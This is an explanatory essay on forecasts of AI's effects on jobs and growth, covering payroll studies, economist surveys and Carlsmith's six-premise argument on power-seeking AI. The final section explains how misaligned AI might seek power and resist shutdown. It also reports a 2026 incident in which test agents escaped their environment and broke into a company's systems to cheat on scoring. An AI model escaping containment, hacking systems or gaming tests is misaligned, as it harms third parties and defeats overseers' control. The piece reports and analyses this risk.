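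New tasks can also create jobs. Goldman Sachs relies on the historical record, in which earlier technologies eventually created enough jobs to replace those they destroyed. Acemoglu doubts that AI will do so quickly enough. When his interviewer mentioned Mercor, a company with a network of over 100,000 freelancers who help train AI, he replied that such jobs are few compared with the number AI could replace. Korinek told Transformer that AI could learn the new jobs too, which would leave displaced workers with nothing to switch to.

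The last factor is how quickly people lose jobs and find new ones. As a rough rule,

added unemployment = share of workers displaced per year × average years each spends out of work

The cases below use invented speeds to show how much this matters.

| Workers displaced | Over | Average time out of work | Added unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10 years | 6 months | 0.45 points |
| 9% | 3 years | 6 months | 1.5 points |
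| 9% | 3 years | 2 years | 6 points |
| 30% | 5 years | 2 years | 12 points |

Briggs's 9 percent could raise unemployment by the half point that Goldman Sachs expected or push it to the bottom of Amodei's range, depending only on how fast the change happens. Acemoglu worries mainly about speed. He says the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years, while AI is changing many sectors at once within a year or two. Retraining normally shortens the time out of work, but it may not help if AI improves faster than people can learn. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that AI could end up taking over the jobs people are seeking.

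Berger expects the opposite, that particular occupations will sometimes change fast but the economy as a whole will take years or decades to change. He thinks many workers will suffer pay cuts and difficult moves, but is reasonably confident that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from data from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the same age group in less exposed ones. The relative fall was 13 percent in data through July 2025 and 16 percent in data through September.

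The August 2026 edition of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen puts the gap at 19 percent. It follows firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Acemoglu also used. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 0.89/1.10, or 81 percent, of what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

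The increase from 13 to 19 percent overstates how fast the gap has grown, because the two earlier figures were adjusted for changes at each firm and the new one was not. On the new measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found several patterns that fit an effect of AI:

- Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.
- The gap comes from less hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations did not lose or leave their jobs more often than others.
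- Young workers' employment fell where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, but not where they mostly use it to help with tasks.
- In the most exposed occupations, young workers' employment fell by about 19 percent in the states that use AI most, and by less in those that use it least.

Base pay hardly changed. Pay may take longer to adjust than hiring, and the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

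### Steady totals

Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6 percent over the same period, and by 4 percent in the most exposed occupations.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Share of the age group in November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Effect on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the two most exposed groups | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| In the three less exposed groups | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
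| All | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

Among young workers, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in exposed jobs. Young workers are also less than a tenth of the sample, so that loss reduced total employment by at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 11, or about 0.6 percent, and growth among older workers easily outweighed it. About half of the 21-point difference between exposed and less exposed young workers comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so a gap of 19 percent doesn't mean that 19 percent of the jobs disappeared.

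The same shares suggest that losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would not by itself raise unemployment to the 10 to 20 percent Amodei forecasts. If entry-level white-collar workers are roughly the 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, they make up under 6 percent of employment. Losing half of those jobs would add less than 3 points to unemployment, even if everyone who lost one kept looking for work and found none, and the rate would reach about 7 percent. A broader definition of entry-level would raise the figure somewhat. But to reach even 10 percent, AI would also have to displace large numbers of experienced workers, and the payroll data show no sign of that so far.

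### Remote work and other explanations

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Economists at Google attributed it to higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed stayed at 18 points. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it might miss some of the effect on office jobs. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, which is harder to explain by interest rates.

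Accounting for education reduces the estimate much more. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9. In a larger sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. It is unclear which estimate to prefer. The smaller one is better if graduates who went through the pandemic are less prepared for work. But AI is particularly good at what people learn from textbooks, so comparing only similarly educated occupations may remove part of AI's effect.

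Exposed occupations also had a boom during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed, their employment of young workers rose 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen 30. The end of the boom can explain the first 13 points of the fall, but not the remaining 17, which came after relative employment had returned to normal in late 2022.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, suggest that remote work may lead firms to prefer people who already know the job, because managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home. The occupations that people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean an identical ranking). Studies that measure only exposure to AI could therefore be measuring the effect of remote work.

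They tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Each factor on its own predicted a similar decline in junior hiring. In occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either AI or remote work, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more by 2025. When the researchers included both factors, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI became much smaller, often too small to distinguish from zero. To check that remote work itself mattered, they looked at firms and regions that had actually offered it in 2021 and 2022, and found similar declines in junior hiring there.

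Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result with the ADP data. Taking remote work into account reduced the gap they found only from 18 points to 15. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, exposure to AI still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. The two teams use different data and define junior workers differently, one by age and the other by position and work history, so neither result refutes the other.

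Remote work plausibly caused part of the decline, and it probably explains what happened in 2023 better than AI does, since few firms had built AI into their work by then. It is less obvious why remote work would keep widening the gap in 2026. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, so they can't show whether AI has become more important since. Lambert and Schindler also say that their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market as a whole.

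The gap may be this large only among ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources have similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is over 20 points in both, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. This suggests a real decline in office jobs for young people, but applying the 19 percent figure to the whole country would be unwise.

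### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

If AI is the cause, firms that use it should have cut junior jobs more than similar firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), using data from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. They compared the people and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with those that hadn't, before and after the tools arrived.

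They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 percent by December 2024. Denmark had the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as the United States, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not reduced their hiring of young people more than other workplaces had.

This is the strongest evidence that something besides AI caused the early part of the decline. It isn't conclusive, partly because the data end before AI agents were widely used. A comparison between firms would also miss any effect that AI had on all of them. For example, firms without AI might have hired fewer beginners because they planned to adopt it later, or because they were losing customers to competitors that already had.

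The surveys also show why heavy use of AI need not reduce employment. Of the workers who used chatbots, 85 percent said they spent the time saved on other work tasks. About 17 percent of workers had new tasks because of AI where their employer promoted it, and about 8 percent did where the employer did not. Much of this new work was checking AI output or fitting the tools into existing routines.

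### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, disagrees with his chief executive about the evidence to date. In July 2026 he reviewed 18 months of the company's research along with recent official data, as Lichtenberg reports. He found that unemployment had risen no more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027. One reason is that Claude doesn't yet handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's database.

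The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, came to a similar conclusion on 14 October. It found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The lab also tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, and found no clear link between that pace and the arrival of AI. It had reported no discernible disruption a year earlier, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).

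Two academic studies agree on unemployment but suggest pay may have changed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) used monthly government survey data through August 2025 and found higher earnings in exposed occupations but no systematic change in unemployment. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, compared occupations whose exposure had risen a lot over three years with others that had similar workforces. Average hourly pay rose about 2 percent more in the first group, but mainly because the people holding those jobs had changed.

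These findings contradict the Stanford results less directly than they seem to. Official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked and can't find a first job as a programmer isn't counted as an unemployed programmer. Studies that combine all ages can also miss a change among workers in their early twenties. The findings are much better evidence against the claim that AI is already pushing large numbers of experienced people out of work than against the Stanford results.

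### Two older forecasts

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Together with other machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could fully take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements to estimate the chance that each of 702 occupations could be automated, based on the dexterity, originality and social skill it requires. The 47 percent is the share of employment in occupations where that chance was at least 70 percent.

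Frey and Osborne explicitly did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, although many people read their claim as a forecast of mass unemployment. American firms now employ over 20 million more people than in 2013, but that growth doesn't test the claim, which was about what computers would be able to do.

The model also made errors about what AI could do. It gave application developers only about a 4 percent chance of automation because their work requires originality, but they are now among the workers most exposed to AI. The results also depend heavily on treating each occupation as a single unit. When Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the separate tasks that individual workers do, they found only 9 percent of jobs at high risk.

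In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI became very good at finding particular problems in particular kinds of scan, but it could not match radiologists across all their image reading within five years. Even if it had, that would not have been reason enough to stop training them, because radiologists also examine patients, carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and hospitals order more scans when they can read them faster. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 50 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to The New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis.

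Software may be repeating the pattern. Programmers use AI heavily, yet their share of American employment rose over the past year, according to Berger. Young developers had more trouble getting hired during the same period, so the occupation as a whole can do well even while beginners struggle.

Both cases are reasons to be suspicious of forecasts that infer job losses directly from what AI can do. They aren't strong evidence that Amodei is wrong, since people tend to remember failed predictions, and the AI of 2016 could do only one narrow task at a time. Radiologists kept their jobs because much of their work consisted of tasks that AI couldn't do. If Amodei is right that AI will become a general substitute for labour, having other tasks to do will protect workers less.

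### The newest data and the years to 2030

Layoffs are very low. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, or 1 percent of their workers, and hired 5.4 million, according to official figures cited in Lichtenberg. In the four weeks to 7 November, an average of 195,000 people a week filed new claims for unemployment benefits, which Goldman Sachs calls the lowest level on record.

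A year and a half into the forecast, its earliest date for 10 percent unemployment has proved wrong, because the rate was 4.2 percent at the end of the first year. The data are less informative about the remaining three and a half years. For unemployment to reach 10 percent by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 10 million, or 240,000 a month. That could happen without more layoffs if employers hired 4 or 5 percent fewer people each month than they do now and just as many people left their jobs. In practice, fewer people would quit if jobs were scarce, so hiring would have to fall further. But new claims for unemployment benefits would give little warning, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim them.

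Unemployment can also rise quickly from a low level, as it did around the 2008 financial crisis, when it went from 5 to 10 percent in under two years. Briggs found that automation does little damage to employment while the economy is healthy and much more in a downturn. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover afterwards. If AI follows that pattern, steady employment in a growing economy is a poor guide to what will happen in the next recession.

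Goldman Sachs forecasts growth of 2.4 percent for 2027, with no recession and another year of few layoffs and little hiring, before AI begins to displace more workers. If that is right, nearly all of the increase in unemployment Amodei predicted would have to happen between the start of 2028 and May 2030. Signs of that increase might appear in the payroll data before the unemployment rate rises. The gap would spread from workers in their early twenties to those in their thirties and forties, and experienced people in occupations exposed to AI would start losing their jobs more often than others.

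## A survey of economists and AI experts that measures disagreement

Economists expect far less unemployment than Amodei does, even if AI advances very quickly. Karger and colleagues found that economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 is 6 percent in that case. They asked people separately how fast AI will advance and what would follow, to find out which of the two questions forecasters disagree about.

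### The three scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. About half of the AI experts were researchers and engineers at AI companies, and the others worked on AI policy at research organisations. Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

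- **Slow progress:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid progress:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can shorten years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

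An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents could assume that regulation or the difficulty of installing AI would keep it out of use.

On average, economists gave slow AI progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. They put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent, compared with 62 percent for AI experts, 55 percent for superforecasters and 59 percent for the public.

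### Forecasts by group

Every group's median forecast of annual GDP growth for 2030 was 2.4 or 2.5 percent, rising to between 3.3 and 3.7 percent assuming rapid progress. The groups differed more about 2050. The table gives their median forecasts, first overall and then assuming rapid progress by 2030.

| | GDP growth a year, overall / rapid | Labour force participation, overall / rapid | Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, overall / rapid |
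|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% | 75% / 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% | 75% / 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 74.5% / 75% |
| Public | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% | 75% / 80% |
| Recent level | 2.4% | 62.6% | 71.2% |

No group's median forecast comes near explosive growth. The changes economists forecast under rapid progress would be large, but each has a precedent. Growth averaged about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939, as Karger and colleagues point out.

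Economists expect labor force participation to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, whereas the Congressional Budget Office expects about 62 percent. Karger and colleagues estimated AI's part in the fall by comparing the 59.2 percent with the 55 percent that economists expect if progress is rapid. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people out of 270 million adults. They round this to 10 million and call it lost jobs, although some of those people might stop working by choice.

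Economists expect rapid AI progress to hurt manual workers more than office workers, the main focus of Amodei's warning. In that scenario, they expect the share of the labour force in skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13 percent in 2025 to 8 percent in 2050, while the white-collar share stays at about 20 percent. AI experts expect the white-collar share to fall to 18 percent, and superforecasters expect it to fall to 16 percent.

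The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist's 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for 2050 were 1 and 7 percent for growth, and 45.5 and 61 percent for participation.

### Why economists expect 2.5 percent growth

Economists expect much better AI but almost unchanged growth because they think moderate AI progress would add little to growth and rapid progress is unlikely. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or 2.5 percent.

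It is also higher than most official and private forecasts. Of nine that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025 to 2029, eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8 percent.

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason. They expect people to use generative AI for 10 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024, and for only 24 percent even if AI progress is rapid. They also expect an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to offset some of the gains.

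Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect little by 2050. In the rapid scenario, AI would by then have outperformed people at most tasks for twenty years. Economists expect people to use it for 62 percent of working hours by then, yet they forecast growth of only 3.5 percent.

Weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe could explain this if people still did some essential work. Some economists also allowed for social unrest, a mass exit from the workforce or a catastrophe, any of which could reduce growth. Other respondents departed from the rapid scenario, mostly by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, so their forecasts may describe a world with less capable robots than the scenario specifies.

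Respondents with the highest growth forecasts more often expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. Karger and colleagues report that some of them doubted US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world.

### Cunningham's claim

In 2025 Cunningham compared published growth forecasts and concluded, in a line Karger and colleagues quote, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differed mainly about how fast AI's abilities will improve, and much less about its current effects, how quickly it will spread, or how easily its output can replace what people produce.

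The assumptions Cunningham lists for each forecast fit this fairly well. Acemoglu, and the International Monetary Fund economists who adapted his method to Europe, mostly used estimates of what existing AI can do. Goldman Sachs left out robots and counted only tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty. In the models that produce growth of 18 or 30 percent, AI takes over harder and harder tasks until it can do nearly everything. The Penn Wharton Budget Model is in between. It assumes that AI's savings per task will rise from 25 to 40 percent over several decades, but that firms will automate only 23 percent of exposed tasks.

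However, a modeller may assume present-day AI because data on it exist, without believing that AI will stop improving. Published models are therefore better evidence of how assumptions differ than of what modellers believe. The models also differ in their assumptions about adoption, as Goldman Sachs's and Acemoglu's do.

### Two invented forecasters

Karger and colleagues tested the claim by calculating how much of the variance in people's forecasts comes from each kind of disagreement. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely numbers are spread.

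Imagine picking a forecaster at random, then a scenario according to that person's probabilities, and then a growth rate from the range that person thinks likely in that scenario. If you did this many times, the growth rates would vary widely. Some of the variance would come from disagreement between forecasters. The rest would remain even if they all agreed, because each of them is uncertain.

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, predict growth in two scenarios, one with rapid progress and one without. In each scenario, both think growth could easily turn out a point above or below their central forecast (a standard deviation of 1 point, and so a variance of 1).

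In the first hypothetical case, Anna and Ben disagree only about the chance of rapid progress. Both expect growth of 4 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it isn't, but Anna puts the chance of rapid progress at 30 percent and Ben at 10 percent. In the second case, they disagree only about the effects of rapid progress. Both give it a 20 percent chance and expect 2 percent growth without it, but Anna expects 5 percent growth with it and Ben expects 3 percent.

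| Source of variance | They disagree only about the chance | They disagree only about the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.04 | 0 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.64 | 1.84 |

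The two kinds of disagreement follow these formulas:

disagreement about the scenario = variance of the probabilities × (difference in average growth between the scenarios)²

disagreement about the effects of rapid progress = average probability of rapid progress × variance of the growth forecasts for it

In the first case, each probability is 0.1 away from the average and growth differs by 2 points between scenarios, which gives 0.1² × 2², or 0.04. In the second, each growth forecast is 1 point away from the average, which gives 0.2 × 1², or 0.20.

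In both cases, Anna forecasts overall growth of 2.6 percent and Ben forecasts 2.2 percent. Yet the method attributes five times as much variance to the disagreement about effects. This is reasonable for measuring how widely growth might vary, but Cunningham wanted to know why people's overall forecasts differ. For that purpose, the method gives too much weight to disagreement about an unlikely scenario.

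### The results

Disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for 16.1 percent of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3 percent. The remaining 84 percent comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The next table gives the same breakdown for other forecasts.

| Forecast | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement within scenarios | Disagreement about the scenario |
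|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2030, economists | 84% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth in 2030, AI experts | 85% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| Growth in 2050, economists | 80% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Growth in 2050, AI experts | 68% | 31.1% | 0.4% |
| Participation in 2050, economists | 60% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Participation in 2050, AI experts | 38% | 61.7% | 0.7% |

Disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is has little effect on economists' growth forecasts, because they expect it to raise growth by only about 1 percentage point. An economist who doubled the probability of rapid progress from 10 to 20 percent would raise their overall forecast by 0.1 points.

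The method can detect the kind of disagreement Cunningham described. Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which one forecaster gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and expects it to raise growth by roughly 4 points, while the other gives it a 40 percent chance and expects roughly 6. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is then accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement within scenarios accounts for 3 percent.

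A second survey, in February 2026, had similar results. Researchers put a shorter version of the questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who answer regular surveys. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the first survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5 percent for 2030.

Karger and colleagues go slightly beyond their result when they conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of "highly capable AI systems". Of the 16.1 percent, only 5.6 points come from disagreement about growth under rapid progress, and the other 10.5 from disagreement about growth under slow or moderate progress. The moderate scenario describes very capable AI, but some of the disagreement behind those 10.5 points may be about immigration, ageing or trade, and would exist without AI.

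The example of Anna and Ben suggests also multiplying the 5.6 by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress. Its contribution to differences in overall forecasts is then about 0.8, which is still larger than the 0.3 from disagreement about the scenario, but less than three times as large. The survey is therefore strong evidence that economists disagree more about the economy than about AI progress, but weaker evidence that they disagree mostly about the economic effects of very advanced AI.

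### Possible problems with the survey

Of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted, only 147 (3 percent) finished the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for the final sample. The economists who answered were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Giving more weight to underrepresented regions and levels of experience made little difference to the main results. But weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between people willing to spend eight hours on a survey and people who aren't.

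The scenarios were also rather vague, so one person might imagine AI that barely counts as rapid progress while another imagines something far more capable. If they then forecast different growth, the method counts this as disagreement about economics even though it is partly about AI. Karger and colleagues accept that this weakens their case against Cunningham, but they think the effect is small because respondents' written explanations suggest that most understood the scenarios similarly.

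Respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecasts and for rapid progress, so the researchers had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. They therefore counted disagreement about which of those two is more likely as disagreement about AI's effects. This can't explain much of the result, because economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Even if half the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, that disagreement would account for less than 4 percent of the variance.

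The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past values. Economists, AI company staff and the general public all gave almost the same overall growth forecast for 2030, as one would expect if they had all started from the same chart. This anchoring could seriously affect the main result, because if economists really expected rapid progress to raise growth by 5 percentage points instead of 1, the same differences in their probabilities would produce 25 times as much variance.

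The researchers capped growth at 10 percent in this analysis to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. A quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more for growth in 2050 under rapid progress, so the cap hides some real disagreement for that group, making disagreement about effects look smaller. The cap also lowers average growth under rapid progress, which makes disagreement about the scenario look smaller too. It is unclear which reduction is larger.

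Finally, the researchers left out answers that contradicted each other. Some people gave rapid progress a substantial probability and a very wide range of outcomes, but gave a narrow range of outcomes overall. No forecast for slow or moderate progress could make those answers consistent. The share of economists' answers with this problem was 11 to 21 percent according to the paper's text, but about 6 to 16 percent according to a table in the appendix. For AI experts' forecasts of growth in 2030, it was 22 percent. The people removed probably gave rapid progress higher probabilities than average, so leaving them out may have reduced the measured disagreement about AI progress.

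### Economists and AI company leaders

The result describes disagreement within the groups surveyed. It may not explain why economists disagree with the heads of AI companies, because the researchers recruited those companies' technical and research staff, not their executives. Karger and colleagues also say that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views of rapid progress.

An economist might give rapid progress a 14 percent chance and expect growth of 3.3 percent with it and 2.3 percent without it. An imaginary company leader might give rapid progress an 80 percent chance and expect 10 percent growth with it, the rate in the future that Amodei described, but the same 2.3 percent without it.

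| | Overall growth forecast |
|---|---|
| Economist | 2.4% |
| Economist who adopts the leader's probability | 3.1% |
| Economist who adopts the leader's view of the effects | 3.4% |
| Company leader | 8.5% |

If the economist agreed with the leader on only one question, their forecasts would still be at least 5 points apart. Most of the gap exists because the leader thinks rapid progress is both likely and very powerful. So Cunningham could be right that beliefs about AI are essential to the widest disagreements, while Karger and colleagues are right that these beliefs explain little of the disagreement among economists.

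### Three disputed assumptions

AI Frontiers divides the dispute into three questions and suggests evidence that could help answer each one.

| Question | Evidence for smaller effects | Evidence for larger effects |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI learn to do hard tasks, such as diagnosing patients? | Copywriters' pay falls, but nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep their value | Pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain |
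| Will institutions let firms use AI widely? | Adoption stalls in regulated industries such as health care | Adoption accelerates in those industries |
| Can AI automate research? | Scientific productivity keeps declining | Research output grows with spending on computing instead of the number of researchers |

The first question is about AI, as Cunningham would expect, and the second is about the economy, as Karger and colleagues would expect. The third is about both, because slow experiments could limit progress even if AI becomes good at research. The survey can't show how much each question matters, because its rapid scenario already assumes that AI can do research and its method doesn't separate disagreement about adoption from disagreement about the value of new discoveries.

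AI Frontiers illustrates the second question by contrasting forecasts from Goldman Sachs and the OECD, although the two are somewhat closer when both are stated as labour productivity.

Pay is a poor test of the first question. Many office workers earn more than care workers, and that gap could narrow if AI took over only easy office tasks and office pay fell, even though AI still couldn't do the hard tasks. Adoption in health care is a better test of the second question because it directly measures what the two sides disagree about.

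In May 2026 AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured the smaller forecasts. Fewer than 10 percent of firms in most industries had adopted AI, according to Census Bureau data, and scientific productivity hadn't visibly improved. But growth accelerates later in most of the larger forecasts, so these findings are only weak evidence against them.

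## AI researchers' probabilities of catastrophe

Karger and colleagues separated the chance of rapid AI progress from its economic effects. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith similarly divided one route to catastrophe into six premises. He estimated a probability for each and arrived at about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. AI Impacts instead asks AI researchers for a single probability.

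### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith, who wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, was concerned about AI systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and a system can't pursue its goal after someone switches it off. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore seek power and resist correction, even though nobody designed it to. Safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

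He contrasts this danger with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI system that sought power would work against the people who wanted to stop it.

Each of his premises assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. Developers can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion.
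2. There are strong incentives to build and use these systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
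6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that humans should always keep power, so the last premise isn't true by definition. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

Many people support this kind of argument by analogy with chimpanzees, whose future depends on human decisions, apparently because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls the analogy suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build and train AI systems.

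Some of the premises look more likely now than in 2021. The Los Angeles Times reports that companies have begun using AI agents to compare insurance plans and negotiate contracts with suppliers, which fits the premise about incentives. There is also some evidence about control from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and then cheat, according to SMARTmania.

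The agents broke into a company's systems because this helped them achieve another goal, which is the kind of behaviour Carlsmith predicted. But that goal, cheating on a test, was very limited, and the damage was far less than $1 trillion. The incident is weak evidence about whether such failures could grow until people permanently lost control.

### Multiplying the premises

Because the six probabilities are multiplied together, small disagreements about each premise lead to large disagreements about the overall probability. The table shows the result for imaginary forecasters who each give all six premises the same probability.

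| Probability of each premise | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5 percent to over 10 percent. He gets this estimate by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. If all six were equally likely, raising each from 61 to 68 percent would raise the estimate from about 5 to about 10 percent, so he could have doubled it without changing his mind much about any one premise.

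New evidence can change the total a lot for the same reason. If a forecaster who gave each premise 61 percent became certain of the first two, the total would rise from 5 to 14 percent. But one very doubtful premise keeps the total low. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that people would fail to stop a power-seeking AI can't get a total above 1 percent, however likely the other premises are.

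Public estimates of the probability of catastrophe cover almost the whole possible range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0 percent from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50 percent from Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100 percent from Eliezer Yudkowsky. It splits the probability into four parts, but sets their values to match the totals these people had already announced. The values therefore illustrate what someone with each view might believe, but they aren't evidence of which view is right.

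Critics of calculations like Carlsmith's argue that splitting an event into many steps makes it look too unlikely, a mistake they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and several cautious answers multiply to a small number. If the right probability for each of six premises were 90 percent and a forecaster said 80, the combined probability would fall from 53 to 26 percent.

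Forecasters also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. If misaligned AI systems had done $1 trillion of damage, we would have learned that they were very capable and that existing safeguards had failed. Total loss of control would then be much more likely than it seems today, and a forecaster who overlooks this will give the fifth premise too low a probability.

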